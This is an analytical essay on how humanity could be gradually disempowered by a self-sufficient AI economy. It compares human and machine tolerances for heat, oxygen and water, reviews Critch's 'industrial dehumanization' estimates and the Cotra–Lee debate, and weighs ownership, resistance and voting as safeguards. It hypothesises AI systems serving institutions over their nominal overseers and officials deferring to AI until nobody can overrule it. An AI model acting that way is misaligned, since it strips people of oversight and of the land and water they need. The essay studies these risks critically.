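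An actor such as a coal company has three kinds of dependence. Biosphere dependence is its need for breathable air, food, fresh water and tolerable temperatures to survive. Economic dependence is its need for human workers and customers. Political dependence is its need for the consent of people who can refuse it through elections, courts or revolt. An actor can lose one kind of dependence and keep the others. An automated mine has few workers, but it still needs a licence and buyers for its ore. A dictator who lives on oil money can ignore voters, but he still needs breathable air.

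### What people and machines can tolerate

| Condition | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | A healthy adult dies within hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C | Air-cooled servers accept air of up to 32–45°C, depending on the model, and chips made for cars work at up to 125°C |
| Oxygen | Normal air is 20.9% oxygen, and people pass out below about 10% | Computers, electric motors and solar panels need none, but engines and furnaces that burn fuel do |
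| Carbon dioxide | Dangerous within half an hour at 40,000 parts per million | No practical limit |
| Fresh water | 2–3 litres a day to drink, and 2,000–5,000 litres to grow a day's food | Almost none with sealed cooling, or 1–2 litres per kilowatt-hour if the cooling evaporates water |
| Energy | About 110 watts, as food | Electricity from any source |

Computers may even do better without breathable air. In 2018 Microsoft filled a container of 855 servers with dry nitrogen, sealed it, and sank it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Six failed in about two years, compared with eight of the 135 in a matching group on land. The engineers suspected the servers lasted longer because there was no oxygen to corrode them and nobody to bump into them.

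Heat would also harm machines much less than it would harm people. A solar panel loses roughly 0.35% of its output for each degree of warming. Global warming of 12°C would start to make the regions where most people now live lethal, but it would reduce a solar-powered producer's electricity by about 4%.

Oxygen depletion is the least plausible of the three shortages in Critch's story. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon would use up around 18,000 billion tonnes of it, or 1.5%, lowering its share of the air from 20.9% to 20.6%. An industry would have to remove more than 30 times as much to bring that share down to 10%, and there is not enough fossil fuel for that. The air would also remain breathable if all the carbon dioxide from burning those 5,000 billion tonnes stayed in the atmosphere, because its concentration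 would be below 3,000 parts per million.

Farmland and fresh water are more serious concerns, because people need a great deal of both and industry has other uses for them. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland, partly to keep water for the island's chip factories. The government compensated the farmers, and Taiwan could import food. An AI producer that needed the same water would have no reason of its own to compensate farmers or import food.

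### What biosphere dependence has done in the climate case

The price that a self-interested emitter sets for itself can be turned into a threshold:

damage per tonne at which an actor makes a cut = cost of the cut ÷ the actor's share of the damage

A country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage will pay $50 to cut a tonne of emissions once that tonne does $500 of damage. Each tonne probably does more harm as the planet gets hotter, so in time the country will cut emissions even if no other country does. Company owners who bear a millionth of the damage would wait until a tonne did $50 million of damage, so their own need for a livable Earth hardly restrains them. An actor that bears none of the damage would have no such reason to cut emissions, however much damage a tonne did.

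Emitters' dependence on the biosphere therefore restrains them mainly through governments, and only late. By the time a tonne of carbon dioxide does $500 of damage, the emissions that made it so harmful are already in the air. But every government will restrict emissions at some level of damage, because its people need to eat and keep cool.

The countries most exposed to climate harm have not, on the whole, cut their emissions most, which suggests that exposure is not a strong motive. The United Kingdom, which has a mild climate, has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. Kuwait recorded 53.9°C in 2016, and weather stations near the Persian Gulf have briefly measured a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, yet the Gulf states have some of the highest emissions per person in the world. Their citizens can afford air conditioning, and their governments depend on oil revenue. The comparison is imperfect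 because many of the most exposed countries are poor and have little to cut.

Exposure seems to matter more when researchers compare similar people. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found in 2020 that support for environmental ballot measures in California was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in neighbourhoods within 5 km of a recent wildfire, but mostly in areas that already leaned Democratic. Roman Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that unusual heat and drought made Europeans more worried about the environment and more likely to vote Green, though less so in poorer regions.

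In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed an explanation that fits this mixed record. They argued that a country pushes for a strict environmental treaty when pollution hurts it badly and cutting emissions is cheap, and resists when the reverse is true. Many Gulf governments face both serious harm and very high costs, so by this account they could either support a strict treaty or resist it.

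Every emitter so far has depended on the biosphere, so nobody can compare them with emitters that did not and measure how much difference that dependence made.

### Why institutions might stop serving people they do not need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is mainly about economic and political dependence. It argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need customers' money and workers' time, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats all of them for long will lose revenue or face a mutiny. If AI systems did the work, paid the taxes and guarded the borders, much of this pressure would disappear, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

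The process could also spread from one institution to another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence governments, which might then do less to protect people from those companies. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary written for people choosing careers, notes that institutions already sometimes fail people, giving harmful pollution as an example, but that they have served human interests on balance, since people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

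States that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, partly test the theory. Many are less democratic than countries that rely on taxes. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, yet many of its people still lacked safe drinking water decades later. Norway also grew rich on oil and looks after its citizens very well, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

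Other cases fit the theory less well. In Qatar and Kuwait, foreigners do most of the work, but the governments spend far more on their own citizens, whose labour they need much less. Eighteenth-century Caribbean sugar planters depended entirely on enslaved workers, yet worked many of them to death because they could buy more. Being needed therefore does little to protect people who are easy to replace and have no right to refuse the work. Citizenship and the vote seem to protect people better, which gives some hope to those who would lose their jobs to AI but keep their political rights.

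Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks even if they are richer than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. The latter could happen if AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. If AI systems can earn more from a field than a farmer can, its owner has a reason to let them use it instead.

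An example shows how strong that pressure could be. A good hectare of wheat yields about 8 tonnes a year, worth perhaps $1,800 and with enough calories for about 30 people. Covered with solar panels, the same hectare would produce about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, at the 10 watts per square metre used earlier. If the electricity sold for one cent more per kilowatt-hour than it cost to produce, the land would earn $8,760. To keep it in wheat, the 30 people would have to match that rent and also pay for the farming, which comes to roughly $350 a year each. Most people in rich countries could easily afford that, but people living on $2 a day would have to spend about half their income. If AI producers valued electricity at ten cents more than it cost, each person would have to pay about $3,000 a year.

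This has not happened on a large scale because demand for electricity is limited, deserts and rooftops are available, and many governments restrict building on farmland. That would change only if the AI industry became very large or those restrictions ended.

Cheaper goods do not necessarily make land cheaper. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with an automated good and one in fixed supply, such as land. In this model, the rent of the fixed good rises exactly when real spending on the automated good falls. Suppose a household spends $600 of its $1,000 on manufactured goods and has $400 left to bid for land. Automation then cuts the price of the goods by 90%. If the household buys five times as many, it spends $300 on them and has $700 left, so it and its neighbours bid up the rent of land. If it buys 12 times as many, it spends $720 and has $280 left, so the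 rent falls.

In this model, who gets land depends on who has money and who already owns land, so relative disempowerment could become absolute. If people owned 1% of an economy 100 times the size of today's, they would have the same income as now and could buy plenty of anything that factories can make. But their 1% of purchasing power might secure only about 1% of the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, enough to feed a few hundred million people. They could get more by spending a larger share of their income on land than the machines did, and they would be much safer if they owned the land to begin with and refused to sell.

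### Critch's "industrial dehumanization"

In 2024 Critch gave a fuller account of how people could lose their place in the economy, which he called "industrial dehumanization". He divides industry into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy supplies what machines need for their own production and upkeep: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains industries that serve people rather than machines, such as farming, health care, education, entertainment and care of the environment. He expects the machine economy to grow while the human economy shrinks, until the machine economy can sustain itself and people die of pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination of these.

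Critch put the chance that humanity does not survive the development of AI at around 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points come from people losing control of one of the first AI systems to match human abilities generally, which he thought would most likely arrive before the end of 2029. The other 50 points come from industrial dehumanization in worlds where people avoid that first disaster. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

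These dates require very fast growth. Energy use would have to double every two years for about two decades before waste heat made large regions too hot for people. Depleting farmland and groundwater might take less growth.

Critch also changed his explanation of why people would let this happen. In the production web of 2021, almost nobody wants the outcome, but competition pushes everyone towards it. In his later account, he expects 1 to 10% of people to knowingly tolerate humanity's replacement, an attitude he calls "successionism". Some would welcome machines as humanity's children, while others would be angry with humanity or care only about their own goals. He compares the short-sighted among them to oil executives who do nothing about global warming. Even perfectly obedient AI systems could then contribute to human extinction, because the people they obeyed would not object to it.

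The evidence on how many AI developers hold successionist views is weak. Critch says that more than 1% of them, and perhaps as many as 10%, seem to accept human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who are not a random sample and might not act on what they say. His argument also depends on this minority becoming powerful enough to overcome everyone else, which could happen if its members gained wealth and influence by automating faster than more cautious people did.

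Critch proposes keeping the human economy strong, so that companies that need living customers will lobby for laws that keep people alive. He co-founded a health care company partly for this reason. Readers asked how people could keep this influence without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they could not, and that people would have to keep some power over machines to survive.

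### How long machines will need people and a steady climate

An industry that killed everyone while it still needed human technicians would soon break down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long this dependence will protect people. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing if every human died. She thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within 20 years, gives 50 years as his middle estimate, and thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

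Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. He also thinks human hands handle objects far better than robot hands do. Cotra suspects the robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems to do those jobs by then, because automating them is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

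Critch's dates are much too early if Lee is right, and at least possible if Cotra is. Even then, self-sufficiency would remove only one obstacle to extinction and would not make it likely.

Machines also depend on the weather more than the table of tolerances suggests. In July 2022, when temperatures in England passed 40°C for the first time, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment in London data centres. A winter storm in February 2021 cut power to chip factories in Texas, and Samsung's took more than a month to return to normal production. In 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene stopped work at the North Carolina mines that supply most of the very pure quartz used in making silicon for chips.

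These failures give AI producers a reason to want a stable climate, and people would benefit if producers acted on it. But most of them came from equipment designed for the old weather, and a company can adapt by installing larger coolers, burying its cables and storing more quartz. Violent storms harm both machines and people, but only people need fertile soil, so a producer that protected itself against floods might still pave over the farmland behind its flood wall.

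### Whether human owners would protect human needs

An AI producer that did not depend on the biosphere might still act as if it did, because its owners were humans who depended on it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay criticising the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, develops this objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. Most people might lose their influence to a small group of rich owners and officials, but the essay argues there is little reason to think those owners would lose theirs.

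The essay also calls for concrete cases in which competition would push people to do something fatal, such as emitting far too much or no longer growing food, and suggests that the pressure would not be strong enough. The main AI companies and countries might have only a few dozen leaders between them. With honest AI advisers, these leaders would learn of the danger early, and they would have excellent reasons to agree on limits.

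Some of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can still get a job, but a person who lives entirely on shares would have nothing to fall back on. They also argued that ownership can become a formality. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A different commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it.

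The two sides also mean different things by a well-behaved AI system. The critic thinks gradual disempowerment is much less worrying if AI systems do what their developers want and settle conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person would. Kulveit and colleagues expect many systems to serve institutions rather than the people who nominally run them. A system that faithfully served a mining company would try to enlarge the mine, and the company might replace a director who objected.

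One co-author replies that safe systems might exist but perform worse than unsafe ones, in which case competition would keep companies from using them. How far human owners could protect human needs would then depend on the cost, just as replacing ozone-destroying gases depended on the price of substitutes. Most owners would probably accept a system that protected farmland if it cost them 1% of profits. If it cost half, some would refuse, and they would gradually buy out the others.

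Even owners who kept full control would not necessarily keep the Earth habitable. The essay suggests that in the worst case leaders could shelter in a bunker, or have their minds copied into computers, while fierce competition continued outside. That might prevent extinction by saving the leaders and their claim on the future, but most people would have neither refuge. Wealth can already make people less dependent on the biosphere on a small scale in the Gulf states, where rich people spend dangerous summers in cooled rooms while poorer people work outside.

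### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedbacks that speed up disempowerment but none that slow it. He thinks people who lose their work and independence are likely to form movements, and may clash with others whose living depends on AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, which makes it less likely that people everywhere would be disempowered together.

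Jedlička's historical examples are only somewhat reassuring. The best known are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 but failed to stop their spread. He notes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Workers resisting AI today may have better means, since many of those threatened are skilled professionals who can organise. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI through a strike in 2023, but such strikes work only while employers still need the strikers.

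Conflict could also make matters worse. A country in a civil war over automation would struggle to protect its rivers, and each side might build more AI systems to defeat the other. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, including the dates Critch gives, but the disruption he expects could end well or badly.

Voting is a less violent way to refuse consent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes making AI agents legally accountable through companies with human owners, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how those rights could lose their effect. Officials find human judgement slow and expensive, so they bypass it. People then get less practice at making decisions and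 become worse at them, which gives officials another reason to rely on AI. People still vote, but eventually nobody in government knows enough to overrule the AI systems.

Climate policy suggests that votes can lose influence in this way even while people still have them. Governments answerable to voters have set many climate targets and missed a good number of them. But most of their voters disliked paying for the measures needed to meet those targets. If people could see their own farmland disappearing, they would press their governments much harder, and a government that still controlled the electricity supply could act on their demands within days.

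### If dependence fades only in part

People may remain at least somewhat useful to machines for a long time, perhaps forever. Lee thinks AI systems could run a whole society well before robots could do every job, with human workers wearing cameras and following instructions through earpieces. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people might be enough to keep such a society going. Lee expects the number to be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because someone has to be on site at every mine and every broken cable.

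Either number would protect humanity from extinction much better than it would protect the Earth. An industry that needed 30 million workers would have to feed them. A hectare of good wheat can feed 30 people, so this would take about a million hectares, less than a thousandth of the world's cropland. Even a varied diet that needed ten times as much land would use less than 1% of it. The industry could house its workers in cooled buildings and pipe in fresh water. The other eight billion people would get nothing from this unless they had some other leverage over the industry.

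Those workers would also have some bargaining power. If nobody else could repair the cables, they could demand farmland and clean rivers for everyone in return for their work. The sugar planters' workers had no such power because the planters could replace them and the law let the planters use force. The last human workers' power would depend on how quickly the industry could train replacements and on whether people still made the laws.

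In a more hopeful version, people drop out of the AI economy and carry on with their own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a slow human economy alongside a booming, increasingly self-contained AI economy, and suggests that inequality among people might even decline after an initial rise. Farmers would go on selling food to teachers and nurses. But the two economies would share the same atmosphere and rivers, so the human one could last only if the AI economy left it enough land and water, whether because the law required it, because people owned them, or because the AI economy had moved elsewhere.

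A government that depended only partly on the biosphere would also have less reason to protect it. Suppose a government came to rely on AI producers for most of its revenue and gave its citizens' losses only a tenth of the weight it gives them now. The country that would have spent $50 to cut a tonne of emissions once that tonne did $500 of damage would then wait until it did $5,000. The government would still act eventually, but the world would be far hotter by then. People might survive the delay if the harm grew slowly. But if industry doubled every two years, the total harm could grow tenfold in less than seven years, and the government might act too late to stop the machines.
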